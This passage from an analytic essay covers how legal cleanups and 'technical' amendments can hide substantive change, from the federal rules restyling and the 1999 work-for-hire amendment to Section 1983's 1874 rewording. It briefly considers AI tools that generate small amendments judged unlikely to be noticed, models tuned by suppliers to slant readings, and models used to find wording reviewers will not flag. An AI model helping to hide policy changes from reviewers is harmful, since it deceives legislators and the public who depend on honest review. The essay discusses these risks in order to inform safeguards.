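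The federal judiciary used a similar test when it rewrote all five sets of federal court rules in plainer language, a project that began in 1991 and finished in 2024. Under the committee note that U.S. Courts published with the new Evidence Rules, a change is substantive if, under existing practice in any circuit, it could lead to a different ruling on whether evidence is admissible. Because the test covers any circuit, a rewrite fails if it resolves an ambiguity by adopting one circuit's reading where circuits disagree. The committee also counted as substantive any change to the procedure for making a ruling, to the way lawyers structure their arguments, or to a "sacred phrase" so familiar that altering it would disrupt practice. Restructuring a rule or replacing a familiar phrase might not alter any result, so those parts of the definition add a safety margin.

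### Edits that can leave the law unchanged

Correcting a misprint, such as a doubled "the", changes nothing if every reasonable reader already ignored the mistake. Correcting a wrong cross-reference is harder, because the editor has to decide what the right one is. Cooper (2004), the civil rules committee's reporter (expert adviser) on the restyling project, gives an example in *Restyling the Civil Rules*. Civil Rule 27 told lawyers to serve a notice in the manner set out in Rule 4(d), but later amendments had turned Rule 4(d) into a provision on waiving service, and nobody could reconstruct exactly what the old reference covered. Pointing to the whole of Rule 4 was a sensible repair, but it expanded the old meaning, so the committee took the change out of the style project and published it as a substantive amendment.

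Plain-language rewriting changes a rule's wording without changing its results. For example, Civil Rule 71 covers enforcing court orders for or against people who are not parties to a case. In the comparison that U.S. Courts published, it shrank from 70 words to 28. The old version treated orders for and against nonparties separately, and the new one applies the same procedure to both. It is hard to construct a case that would come out differently under the new version.

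A provision is spent, and safe to repeal, when nothing that could still happen would trigger it. San Francisco's duty to report on newspaper racks is nearly spent, though it would matter again if the city put the racks back. An expired grant program can look spent while a few recipients still owe repayments under its terms. Provisions that abolish something also need care. Civil Rule 60(b) abolished several ancient writs (court orders), and Cooper wondered whether any modern lawyer would think of reviving them. But a 2004 federal appeals court decision shows that one of the writs had survived its formal abolition.

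### Five edits to one clause

Take an invented housing regulation:

> (a) "Tenant" means a person who rents an entire home. "Lodger" means a person who rents a room in the landlord's own home.
>
> (b) Each year a landlord shall test a tenant's smoke alarm and, in a building from before 1990, the wiring.
>
> (c) The landlord shall give the tenant a copy of the results.

Other parts of the regulation use the word "lodger", and the housing statute already requires landlords to give tenants a copy of the results. An editor makes five changes, each starting from the original text.

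| Edit | Test case | Old result | New result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "And" becomes "or" in (b) | The landlord of a 1970 building tests only the alarm | Breach | No breach |
| "Shall" becomes "may" in (b) | A landlord tests nothing | Breach | No breach |
| The two definitions become one: "tenant" means anyone who rents a home or a room in one | A homeowner rents out a spare room and never tests the alarm | No breach | Breach |
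| "In a building from before 1990" moves to the start of (b) | The landlord of a 2005 building never tests the alarm | Breach | No breach |
| The editor deletes (c) because it "only repeats" the statute | None today, if the statute matches (c) in every respect | Same | Same |

The second edit is clear-cut because (b) plainly imposes a duty, but real uses of "shall" are often less clear. Cooper calls it a word of "soft command" that frequently leaves some discretion. For almost 70 years, Civil Rule 56 told courts that they "shall" grant summary judgment, meaning judgment without a trial, when the important facts are not in genuine dispute and the law favors one side. The style project had banned "shall", so in 2007 the committee changed it to "should", because it believed judges had limited discretion to refuse. Critics thought the correct translation was "must". According to *Must, Should,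 Shall* (Gensler, 2010), a committee member's account, the committee then decided to restore "shall" because it had intended no change either time and the old, ambiguous word was the safest way to leave the dispute as it had been.

Editors are most likely to merge definitions when two terms look like synonyms. In ordinary speech, "automobile" and "vehicle" often mean the same thing. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Quebec law an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle moves by mechanical or human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so an editor who standardizes on one term may change which rules apply to cyclists.

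A qualifier also moved in the court rules. Under the old Civil Rule 34(a), a party could ask an opponent for documents or tangible things, or for entry onto land. A limit on the scope of the request came right after "tangible things" and seemed, grammatically, to apply only to those. The new rule puts the limit at the start, where it governs every kind of request. Kimble (2025), in *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules*, presents this as an improvement in style, and it is one if courts already applied the limit that way. The wording alone doesn't show whether they did, so an editor would have to check the case law.

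### Deleting text because it looks redundant

Pruning projects routinely involve the fifth kind of edit, which is the hardest to judge. Deleting (c) is harmless only if the statute matches it completely. If the statute defines "tenant" more narrowly, some people lose their right to a copy. If a landlord can lose a rental license for breaking the regulation but can only be fined for breaking the statute, the deletion reduces the penalty. Even an exact duplicate can matter later. If the legislature repeals its version, the regulation might preserve the duty, as long as the agency still has the power to impose it. An agency may reasonably decide to give up this backup, but that is a policy decision.

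Courts also presume that every provision has some effect. This principle, called the canon against surplusage, was central to *Pulsifer*. Anyone with a 3-point offense and a 2-point violent offense already has at least five points, so subparagraph A added nothing on Pulsifer's reading. Removing it would leave "the exact same people eligible", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary. The Court treated this as a strong reason to reject that reading.

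Suppose a reviewer had read the provision as Pulsifer did and deleted A as redundant. On the government's reading, only A excludes a defendant with three nonviolent 2-point offenses, so the deletion would have made that person eligible. It would also have removed one of the main arguments for the government's reading of B and C. A reviewer can't tell whether a passage is redundant without first interpreting the rest of the provision, and the passage may be evidence of how to interpret it.

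Keeping every redundancy can cause problems too. The Evidence Rules committee cut phrases such as "in all cases" because emphasis in one rule can imply that other rules apply less strictly. But Cooper reports that veteran lawyers and judges repeatedly fought to keep unnecessary cross-references, because they had learned from experience that reminders make people follow a rule. Deleting a reminder may therefore reduce compliance even if it doesn't change what the law requires.

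### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

Replacing "and" with "or" in the housing regulation let a landlord skip the wiring test, while cutting 60% of the words in Rule 71 had no apparent effect. The length of a redline (a marked copy showing every deletion and addition) is therefore a poor measure of legal effect, as are Ohio's word totals.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) measured how poorly similarity of wording tracks legal effect. Baral took sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and made 373 tiny edits, such as changing "must" to "may" or "before" to "after", or multiplying an amount by ten. On average, the edits preserved 93% of the words. Baral then tested seven measures that software commonly uses to compare meaning. The edits moved the scores only 2% to 4% of the way from "identical" to "unrelated".

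A language model asked to grade the pairs for legal meaning did better, but it still gave the altered sentences an average of 6.7 out of 10. It also deducted far more points for turning a duty into a permission than for the reverse, although both change the law. The best method checked whether each sentence logically implied the other, and its scores moved 67% of the way. That result may overstate how well the method works, because its training data contains many similar contrasts. Baral also did not test it on harmless paraphrases, so its false-alarm rate on them is unknown.

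### Effects in other laws

An edit to one provision can preserve that provision's effect but change the effect of another. The equivalence test should therefore compare the whole body of law containing T with the same body after T′ replaces T.

Renumbering is the simplest example. Article 111 of Vietnam's 2012 Labor Code covered annual leave, but in the 2019 code it covers weekly breaks, according to *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026). Of the 178 article numbers found in both codes, 155 now have largely different wording. The 2019 code was a full replacement, but a cleanup that renumbers provisions also leaves old citations pointing to the wrong rules. If an outdated citation is in a binding regulation, someone has to decide which rule it refers to. The US committees avoided this problem by keeping every rule number.

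Shared vocabulary creates similar links. Kimble, one of the project's style consultants, recalls that the drafters of the new bankruptcy rules could not even add a hyphen to "small business case", because the Bankruptcy Code defines that phrase.

Re-adopting a rule can have a legal effect even when its meaning stays the same. A federal court rule overrides conflicting laws already in force when it takes effect. If the 2007 rewrite had given every civil rule a new date, an old rule might have overridden a statute that Congress passed after the rule was first adopted. Comparing the old and new wording of a single rule would not have revealed this problem. The drafters solved it with Rule 86(b), which keeps the original dates for this purpose and appears in draft in the *Supersession Memorandum*.

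### Can anyone promise "no substantive change"?

Cooper reports that practicing lawyers almost universally objected when they heard about the plan to restyle the civil rules. Part of this was ordinary resistance to change, but they also had a good argument. Making a rule clearer affects how people apply it, no two words are exact synonyms, and opposing lawyers will search every new phrase for an advantage. A civil procedure teacher writing for FindLaw added that rewriting the law without changing its meaning, even if someone managed it, would have no clear point.

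That last argument is weak, because a text that gives the same results can still be much easier to read. The same teacher noted that many students had bought a study aid that translated the old rules into plain English. But the main objection is correct if the promise means that someone has proved equivalence. A proof that an edit didn't change the law has to cover every case, since a single counterexample would refute it. Cooper, who defended the project, conceded that some meanings would change.

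Trained readers also find equivalence hard to judge. Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students grade, on a ten-point scale, how well 297 insurance clauses kept their legal meaning after GPT-4 simplified them. The students agreed only 26% of the time. Most were so reluctant to call two texts equivalent that the researchers softened the top grade to "tends to be preserved". A ten-point scale makes exact agreement unlikely, and the students saw each clause without the rest of the contract, so lawyers with the full contract would probably do better.

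Two versions of a provision can sometimes be proved equivalent once somebody has translated them into logic. In 1957 Layman Allen used a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false conditions, to show that a formalized version of part of the US tax code matched the original. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, automated this kind of comparison. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, then used a solver (software that searches through the possible combinations) to list those on which two trees gave different answers.

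One test case involved a system, sold for police use, that infers people's race from their faces. Eight of the models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits it, because their trees encoded an exception in the Act differently. Four trees exempted any law enforcement use, while the other four also required that the police had lawfully acquired the data. Legal commentators disagree about the exception too. Even among the pairs of trees with the most structure in common, fewer than half were logically equivalent.

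Vernie and Grabmair suggest running the same comparison on a statute before and after an amendment. This would give a lawyer a list of specific cases to examine, which is more useful than a similarity score. But the solver compares translations of the law, so it can't detect a mistake that both translations share. It also can't determine whether a contract term is "unfair" when the tree treats that as a yes-or-no condition.

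For most cleanups, "no substantive change" can mean that the remaining disagreements are few, that everyone can see them, and that someone with authority has decided each one, but not that someone has proved equivalence. The federal court rules came fairly close to this standard. A law professor reviewed each first draft and listed possible substantive changes, and the committees and the public then reviewed later versions. Kimble writes that if even a small minority of a committee thought a change was substantive, that view usually prevailed. Where nobody could tell what the old words meant, the drafters kept them. For example, Rule 59(a) still allows a new trial for any reason for which courts have "heretofore" granted one, which could mean before 1937 or before today. The judiciary's archive has more than 750 documents on such points for the civil rules alone.

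Kimble reports that only a small number of the rules needed adjustment afterwards, although the team had changed every sentence of the Evidence Rules. Kimble was assessing a redraft he had worked on, and his count can't include changes that nobody has noticed. The process still went wrong with Rule 56, but the committee had explained its choice of "should" in a published note, critics responded, and the committee reversed the change within three years. The health department's wider cross-reference in the ombudsman rule may have been just as defensible, but the label "Correct Reference" gave readers no sign that there was anything to dispute.

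## How a policy change can pass as cleanup

When a cleanup changes the law, comparing the old and new texts shows what changed but not why. The health department's wider cross-reference, for example, could have been a mistake or a choice that someone thought too small to mention. The cause matters because it determines which safeguard would work, such as proofreading for mistakes or a ban on secret amendments for changes slipped in by lobbyists. Asking who knew about the change and what the people approving it were told can help identify the cause.

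### Four routes

| Route | Who knew | What the approvers heard | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unnoticed mistake | Nobody | That the text was right, which the editor believed | Known cases |
| A deliberate insertion under a technical label | Whoever asked for the words, and usually the drafter | That the change was technical | At least one well-documented case, with disputed motives |
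| An instruction to the editor that already contains a policy choice | The official who gave the instruction | Often only the resulting edits | Known instructions, but no count of how often approvers miss the choice |
| A slant or alteration from the tool or its supplier | Perhaps the supplier, perhaps nobody | Nothing | Only a possibility so far |

Mistakes are the easiest to document. The code of 1874 contained many, and Kingsland's council passed a water fee that the city's superintendent called an error. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) recall that what they call a four-word typo in the Affordable Care Act put health coverage for more than 7 million Americans at risk in 2015. Asking editors about their motives won't uncover a mistake, because they don't know they made one.

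An instruction can change policy even when the editor follows it correctly. Suppose an official tells staff, or a model, to delete every requirement that no statute expressly demands. Each deletion is mechanical, but the decision to keep only the legal minimum is a policy. DOGE's SweetREX tool also works from instructions of this kind, since somebody had to decide what makes a rule a candidate for repeal. A legislator or agency head who sees a thousand deletions, each marked "not required by statute", may never consider whether keeping only the minimum was the right goal.

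The fourth route is possible at scale only with AI tools. A supplier could tune a model to read statutes narrowly, or a model could have a bias that nobody intended. Sanders and Schneier list manipulation by AI developers among the risks of AI-written law, but they give no example and compare it to what lobbyists already do. This route isn't yet a known cause of hidden changes, but it deserves precautions, mainly because one supplier may serve many governments.

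The routes can also combine, as when a lobbyist knows what a clause does but the staff member who inserts it believes it is harmless. Something like this may have happened in 1999.

### Four words in a satellite television bill

Under the US Copyright Act of 1976, authors who sign away a copyright can cancel the transfer after 35 years. The right protects people who sold a work cheaply before anyone knew its value. Authors who signed contracts in 1978, when the act took effect, could first cancel the transfers in 2013. But authors have no such right over a "work made for hire", because the law treats the employer or the company that commissioned the work as its author.

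Jeweler (2001), in *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"*, a report for Congress, explains that a commissioned work counted as made for hire only if it belonged to one of nine categories, such as translations, atlases and contributions to collective works, and the parties agreed in writing that it was made for hire. Sound recordings were not on the list, but record companies routinely called albums works made for hire in their contracts. A contract can't add a category to a statute, but the companies argued that songs on an album already qualified as contributions to a collective work. A federal district court held in 1999 that a sound recording fit none of the nine categories, but the broader question remained open.

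In November 1999 Congress answered it by adding the words "as a sound recording" to the list. The amendment appeared under the heading "Technical Amendments" in a bill about satellite television, which became part of a 1,740-page spending bill. Salon's *Four little words* (2000) reports that Mitch Glazier, chief counsel of the House copyright subcommittee, inserted the amendment at the request of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group. Glazier, who later went to work for the RIAA, consulted a handful of congressional aides and described the change as technical and noncontroversial. No member sponsored it, and no committee held a hearing on it.

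Margaret Cone, a lobbyist who often represented artists, was tipped off about the amendment. On November 16 Cone searched one pending bill and found nothing, then searched the satellite bill and found the amendment "on a fluke" in a section of definitions. Cone's protests did not stop it. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000), the record of a later hearing, a union official phoned Representative Howard Berman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, on November 18 and faxed him a letter of objection. The House was already debating the spending bill and passed it half an hour after the fax. The Senate passed it that night, and President Clinton signed it on November 29.

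Participants disagreed about how secret the process had been. Representative Rick Boucher told The Austin Chronicle's *Work for Hire* (2000) that a staff member had added the amendment "literally in the dark of night" and that nobody had noticed it in a document of hundreds of pages. But at the hearing, Boucher declined to make that accusation and acknowledged that the loss of rights might have been inadvertent. The subcommittee's chairman, Howard Coble, said that two staffers had raised the idea days before the negotiations ended, that all the negotiators' staff had discussed it, and that nobody had objected. Berman knew about the amendment and thought it was technical. Representative Bob Goodlatte, one of the negotiators, had supported it and still thought it merely clarified the law. Zoe Lofgren said that members who, like her, were not negotiators had trusted the description.

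The government's own expert had not raised concerns at first either. Marybeth Peters, who ran the Copyright Office, testified that when someone first asked her about the amendment, she expected performers to dislike it but thought it reflected existing practice. For years, the office had registered recordings as works made for hire without checking whether they qualified. By the May 2000 hearing, Peters had concluded that the amendment was a substantive change that deprived performers of important rights. Asking an expert is a good safeguard, but Peters's first answer, given under time pressure, was wrong.

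The RIAA said it had needed the amendment for a different law, against people who register celebrities' names as web addresses and demand payment for them. Part of that law depended on the definition of works made for hire, so musicians would benefit only if their recordings fit the definition. Artists had lobbied for the web address law, which makes the explanation more plausible. But Congress broadened that law's wording, and the amendment turned out to be unnecessary for it. Billboard, the music trade magazine, also found that an RIAA lawyer had sought much the same copyright change in 1990. The RIAA's general counsel said the association's current leaders had learned of this only later.

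The record industry clearly wanted these words, and Congress passed them under a technical label. It is less clear whether anyone who used that label knew it was false. Berman insisted there was no conspiracy, and Lofgren defended Glazier as honorable. I don't put much weight on colleagues' praise for each other, but the industry's legal argument was serious, and anyone who believed it would have seen the amendment as a clarification.

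Berman eventually told the subcommittee that when two groups hold reasonable but opposite views of what the law means, an amendment that adopts one of them is not technical. This was a better view of the label than his first. The federal judiciary used the same test for its plain-language rules, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The amendment failed the test because it took away an argument that musicians could previously have made in court.

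Musicians, including Don Henley and Sheryl Crow, organized against the amendment, and in August 2000 the record companies agreed to ask Congress for a repeal. If Congress had only deleted the four words, a court might have inferred that it now meant to exclude sound recordings. In the *Work Made For Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000*, which became law on October 27, Congress therefore struck the words retroactively and told courts to read the definition as if neither the amendment nor its deletion had happened. The repeal took eleven months, a hearing and negotiations between the two sides' lawyers. Jeweler points out that it left the original question unsettled.

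The Congressional Record for September 19, 2000 shows that the House passed the repeal immediately after a separate bill that corrected spelling, punctuation and alphabetical order in copyright law. Coble introduced the corrections bill as making "purely technical amendments". He and Berman spoke briefly in favor, and nobody else asked for time. The corrections bill was probably harmless, but most members could only have known that by trusting the same kind of assurance they had trusted the year before.

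### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. McKay (2019) argues in *Buying Amendments?* that campaign contributions are most likely to bring results when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit to a group without attracting negative attention. A small amendment fits these conditions much better than a whole bill, which needs many supporters and draws public scrutiny.

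McKay tested the idea on the Senate Finance Committee's work on health reform in 2009. The data included 564 amendments that senators offered in committee and written requests from 866 groups. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*, McKay matched the lobbyists' wording to the senators' using plagiarism-detection software, among other methods. Groups that gave more money had more success, especially with amendments in committee. *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, a related paper by McKay, found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others to see their requests introduced as amendments.

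The link between money and success doesn't prove that the money bought the amendments. Lobbyists tend to raise funds for senators who already agree with them, and some of those senators would have offered the same amendments anyway. The shared wording is better evidence for a narrower claim, that an interest group's text can end up in a legislator's amendment almost unchanged. These amendments were also proposed openly as changes to a major bill. Few needed to pass as cleanup, because an amendment can escape attention just by being small.

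Sanders and Schneier's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) describes how software could produce microlegislation in bulk. A language model would propose small changes to a bill and predict whether a human reader would recognize each one as substantive. A second system would estimate how much money each change would make for a client. A third would work out which legislators to approach, using past contributions and votes. The client could then pick the few amendments with a large payoff and a low risk of discovery.

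The second step worries me most for cleanup bills, which offer thousands of small edits to choose from and which readers expect to be dull throughout. Lobbyists' use of such a system was described as hypothetical, and McKay's research shows only that people already do the work by hand. Current models can draft the amendments and explain their likely effects. They can't supply the access and money that persuade a legislator to introduce one, so Sanders and Schneier expect the main beneficiaries to be interests that are already influential. The biggest change may come in state and local legislatures, where lobbyists currently have to choose their targets. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that state legislatures with fewer resources borrow more of their bill text from elsewhere, including from lobbyists.

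### The Energy Department's "unnecessary" rules

In May 2025 the US Department of Energy tried to repeal several civil rights provisions through direct final rules, a shortcut for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. The case has no reported connection with AI, but it shows what happens when an agency labels a controversial change uncontroversial.

One rule removed a requirement that buildings constructed or altered by recipients of department funding be accessible to disabled people. Others concerned schools and universities that receive the funding. Higher Ed Dive reports that one would have ended a duty to let girls try out for a boys' team in a noncontact sport if the school had no equivalent girls' team. Another would have removed protection for programs that give women opportunities in fields such as science and technology. The department also sought to rescind regulations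 on loans to minority-owned businesses. On the same day, it used the same procedure to rescind financial assistance rules that the Department of Energy (2025) called "outdated", which sounds closer to the procedure's normal use.

The Department of Energy's *Rescinding New Construction Requirements Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs* (2025) calls the accessibility requirement "unnecessary and unduly burdensome" because another provision already prohibits discrimination in general terms. The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If the general ban already required everything in the deleted text, builders would still have to do all of it. Duplicate rules can add pointless paperwork, but this provision was about the design of buildings, so deleting it would relieve builders of a burden only if they could then construct a building that the old rule would have forbidden. The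 deletion would also have taken away some builders' useful assurance that they would comply if they followed a named federal accessibility standard.

The White House's regulatory office had classed the rule as not significant and did not review it, so public comment was the main outside check. The department would count adverse comments only if, alone or together, they raised a serious issue about each of the rule's independent grounds. That test is harder to meet than the one ACUS recommends.

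The comments easily met even the stricter standard. The attorneys general of 21 states and the District of Columbia filed a *Significant Adverse Comment and Request for Immediate Withdrawal of Direct Final Rule* (2025) against the construction rule. In a letter on one of the sex discrimination rules, the Maryland Attorney General argued that the department was trying to get around the legally required notice and comment. A group of administrative law experts also objected to the procedure, according to Education Week (2025). Higher Ed Dive reported that the athletics rule alone drew more than 21,000 comments, many of them opposed.

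The department had promised to respond to significant adverse comments by either withdrawing a rule or issuing a new one that answered them. E&E News' *DOE axes sex discrimination rule after pushback* reports that it withdrew the athletics rule in September 2025 to "focus its limited resources on other priorities" and kept open the option of proposing the same change again. For several other rules, it did neither. In July 2025, the Department of Energy acknowledged significant adverse comments on the construction rule and postponed it to September. It then postponed the rule to December, and that month it announced a further delay to March 2026. In June 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) delayed the minority business loans rule for the fifth time. These delays kept the old protections in force but left the people who rely on them unsure whether the changes would take effect on the next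 date.

The label failed here because people with a strong interest in the provisions read the notices. The titles also helped, since anyone searching for "nondiscrimination" would find a rule called "Rescinding Regulations Related to Nondiscrimination". A rule called "Technical Corrections" that changed payment terms for a small program might have drawn no comments at all. The case is therefore encouraging for prominent rights with organized defenders, but we can learn little from it about obscure provisions.

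The construction notice also gives an example of an instruction that contains a policy choice. The department says it expects the repeal to count as a deregulatory action under the president's ten-for-one order. Because the department disclosed this, readers could see the policy and oppose it.

### Does AI make hidden changes more likely?

AI should lead to more changes in law passing unread if three premises are all true. First, AI makes editing easier, so governments will edit more law. Second, the number of experts who can check the edits won't grow as fast. Third, reviewers decide how closely to read a text partly from its label, so they will skim most of what is labeled cleanup.

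A simple formula shows what the conclusion depends on. The expected number of hidden changes is *N × p × m*, where *N* is the number of edits, *p* is the share that alter legal effect without anyone saying so, and *m* is the share of those that reviewers miss. Some invented numbers give a sense of scale:

| Scenario | Edits (*N*) | Undisclosed substantive edits (*p*) | Missed in review (*m*) | Hidden changes |
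| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful manual cleanup | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| Ten times the volume, weaker review | 10,000 | 2% | 30% | 60 |
| Ten times the volume, better editing and review | 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 |

More editing therefore leads to more hidden changes unless the share of edits with an error that reviewers miss falls enough to offset it. If the volume of editing rises tenfold, that share has to fall to a tenth of its earlier level to keep the number of hidden changes the same.

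The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Searching and drafting clearly take less effort than they used to, and San Francisco's review might not have happened otherwise. Sanders and Schneier suggest that one AI tool could do as much for a legislative office as several extra staff, letting it work on more bills and put more detail in each. But requests to the House drafting office have grown only modestly, and Ohio and Virginia made large cuts because politicians had ordered them. Easier editing makes more changes possible, but people with an agenda still decide whether to make them.

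The second premise looks right for the US federal government at the moment. The Transportation Department plans to draft faster with fewer attorneys, and the House drafting office now has its formatting-only track. But these are choices about staffing and workload, and a government could use some of its savings from drafting to hire more reviewers. The 1999 amendment also shows that having experts isn't enough. Congress had the head of the Copyright Office on hand, but it was negotiating a bill that had to pass. Sanders and Schneier similarly argue that the main problem with very long bills is that legislators can't easily reject one bad provision without endangering the whole bill, rather than that they lack time to read every page.

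The best evidence for the third premise is that some labels reduce scrutiny by law. For example, the labels on the health department's corrections exempted them from both public comment and White House review. Lofgren's testimony suggests that labels also reduce scrutiny informally. The Energy Department's experience is the main counterexample. A text can also go unread without a label, as in Kingsland, where the council passed an ordinance with obvious local errors even though nobody had described the ordinance as technical. Labels probably matter most where no organized group has a reason to distrust them.

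The strongest reply to the whole argument is that AI also reduces the work of reading bills. Cone found the copyright amendment by luck after a tip. Today a musicians' union could have a model search all 1,740 pages for anything affecting performers within minutes of the bill's release. Sanders and Schneier give a more routine example: an AI reviewer notices that an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters but omits one of them in one place. Small groups that could never monitor every bill would gain the most. I think the reply is right about changes whose effect is visible in the text. For bills that many outsiders care about, easier reading could well outweigh the extra volume.

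AI review is weaker in other cases. Someone hiding a change can use the same models to test which wording a reviewer is least likely to flag. A review also has to come early enough for people to act on it, and Berman received the objection when the House was already debating the bill. Before that, he and Peters both knew about the four words but misjudged them. A model might have explained to them the dispute over musicians' rights, but only if they had doubted the word "technical" enough to ask.

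## The federal codification of 1874 and its unauthorized changes

Congress has rewritten all the general federal statutes together only once, in the Revised Statutes of 1874. The rewrite changed the law, although the members who steered it through Congress promised that it did not. Two of the changes are in a single sentence about civil rights, and lawyers still disagree about how to treat them.

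### Drafting and undrafting

In June 1866 Congress authorized the president to appoint three commissioners to "revise, simplify, arrange, and consolidate" the general statutes. They had not finished when their three years ran out, so Congress gave them three more years, according to the House Committee on Revision of the Laws' *Creating a Commission to Codify, Revise, Double Index, and Annotate* (1919).

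*Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* (Jaicomo and Nelson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the commissioners' work. The 1866 act told them to drop obsolete provisions, but also to "reconcile the contradictions, supply the omissions, and amend the imperfections" of the old text. If they suggested a change of substance, they had to explain it in a comment beside the section. Later writers often say that the commissioners had no power to change the law, which oversimplifies these instructions.

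The revisers could not have copied the old words unchanged. Tress (2010), in *Lost Laws*, quotes their report that where several acts modified each other, they could not state the "united effect without writing a new statute". They also had to save space. Jaicomo and Nelson estimate that the revisers cut more than 13,000 pages to under 2,700, mostly by leaving out law no longer in force but partly by shortening what remained. Their draft reduced one section of a 1790 act from 124 words to 25.

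The commissioners delivered the draft in 1872, and the House committee in charge decided that it changed too much. The committee's reason was largely procedural. If the bill contained even one deliberate change of policy, every member could propose others, and a bill covering all of federal law would never pass. The committee therefore decided to accept no changes of substance, a stricter rule than the commissioners had worked under.

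In 1873 Congress set up a joint committee, which hired Thomas Jefferson Durant, a Washington lawyer, to undo the commissioners' changes. He had nine months to restore the original meaning wherever the draft departed from it. He was to leave changes of phrasing alone, so he had to decide which changes altered the meaning. The finished revision had about 5,600 sections, or roughly twenty per calendar day. Durant made well over a hundred corrections. The 1790 section had 42 words in the finished revision, a few more than in the commissioners' draft.

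The House then held two night sessions a week to look for changes of meaning, and adopted many more amendments to restore the old law. Representative Benjamin Butler assured members that the committee had not tried to change the law "in a single word or letter", though he allowed for human error. The Senate passed the bill after a few minutes of discussion, and it became law in June 1874.

### Why the errors mattered

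Because the Revised Statutes were an enacted code, lawyers could not correct a mistake by citing the original act. Winston explains in *The Revised Statutes of the United States* that section 5596 repealed the earlier statutes that the revision covered, and a separate act made the printed volume legal evidence of the law.

The repeal also made omitting a clause more dangerous than omitting a whole act. Section 5596 repealed only acts that were at least partly included in the revision, so an act the revisers overlooked entirely stayed in force. But if they included most of an act and left out one clause, that clause was repealed. Appropriations acts and local or temporary laws were exempt.

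### Two changes in one sentence

In 1871 Congress gave people a right to sue state officials who violated their constitutional rights. Much of the debate was about the South, where state courts and sheriffs were failing to protect freed slaves and their allies. Section 1 of the 1871 act became section 1979 of the Revised Statutes and is now section 1983 of Title 42 of the US Code. The revisers moved its rules on which courts could hear these cases to other sections and reworded the rest.

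| | Act of 1871 | Revised Statutes of 1874 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is liable | "any person" acting under state authority | "Every person" acting under state authority |
| For violating which rights | Those "secured by the Constitution of the United States" | Those "secured by the Constitution and laws" |
| What happens if state law disagrees | The official is liable, "any such law … custom, or usage of the State to the contrary notwithstanding" | The text no longer mentions it |

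Changing "any" to "every" made no difference, but each of the other two changes can alter the result of a case. Suppose a state official refuses a payment that a federal statute guarantees, without violating the Constitution. The person owed the payment had no claim under the 1871 wording of this section but may have one under the 1874 wording. Now suppose an official violates the Constitution but would have a defense under state law. The 1871 wording required courts to disregard contrary state law, while under the 1874 wording courts have to work out whether the defense applies.

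None of the checks stopped either change. The commissioners put no comment beside the section, and Durant left it alone. Representative William Lawrence then compared the old and new versions of several civil rights provisions, including this one, for the House and praised them as "a fair specimen" of the work. Nobody objected, even though the House in effect had a redline in front of it.

### The words the revision added

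For about a century, people used Section 1983 mainly to enforce constitutional rights. The words "and laws" became important when the Supreme Court grew less willing to let people sue under federal statutes that don't expressly provide for lawsuits, because Section 1983 offered another way to sue. *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983*, a 2023 Volokh Conspiracy post by the law professor William Baude, tells this history and concludes that Congress added the words basically by accident.

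In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), the Court nevertheless enforced them, holding in an opinion by Justice Brennan that a statute covering rights under the "Constitution and laws" covers rights under federal statutes. The Court did not take at face value the codifiers' "customary stout assertions" that they had only clarified and reorganized the law. It reaffirmed the decision in June 2023, in *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski*, though by then it had narrowed the range of statutes that people can enforce this way.

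An unexplained two-word addition therefore let people sue over violations of federal statutes. Many of them would consider this a good result, but no legislator is known to have proposed it, and the House approved it in a bill that members believed did not change the law.

### The clause it dropped

The missing clause bears on qualified immunity, a defense that protects officials from paying damages. The Supreme Court introduced it in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), a case about Mississippi police, to protect officers who had acted in good faith. The modern version protects any official who did not violate "clearly established" law, so someone can prove that an officer violated the Constitution and still lose because no earlier decision had found similar conduct unlawful.

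The Court reasoned that officials had such defenses at common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions, and that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to abolish them. Section 1983 did not appear to mention these defenses. In *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, Reinert (2023) argues that the version Congress passed in 1871 did address them. Reinert reads a state's "custom, or usage" to include its common law, as did a senator who opposed the bill. Other opponents complained that officials would have to pay for honest mistakes, and no supporter contradicted them.

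Judge Don Willett of the federal appeals court in New Orleans called the argument "game-changing", and the *New York Times* reported in a headline that 16 crucial words had gone missing. But the words had never been very hard to find. Jaicomo and Nelson found at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions that quote or discuss the clause, though according to Reinert none of them applied it to immunity. The plaintiffs in *Pierson* cited it in their brief, but the Court's opinion doesn't mention it.

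Reinert concedes that the clause is "not formally positive law", because the 1874 revision replaced the act that contained it, but thinks it is still powerful evidence of what Congress wanted. Baude, who is also a critic of qualified immunity, is skeptical. The revisers dropped the clause and added "and laws", probably both by mistake, and Congress enacted both changes. Baude argues that if *Thiboutot* was right to enforce the words Congress added, courts are presumably also right to ignore the words it repealed.

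This is a good argument against anyone who wants to keep only the change they like, but it doesn't show which text courts should apply. A judge could consistently apply the 1874 wording, which gives people more rights to sue over and officials a better claim to immunity. A judge could also treat both changes as errors and go back to the 1871 text, which would reverse both effects, although *Thiboutot* and *Talevski* are now precedents against doing so. Jaicomo and Nelson defend the remaining position, that the two changes are different in kind.

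### Was the clause redundant?

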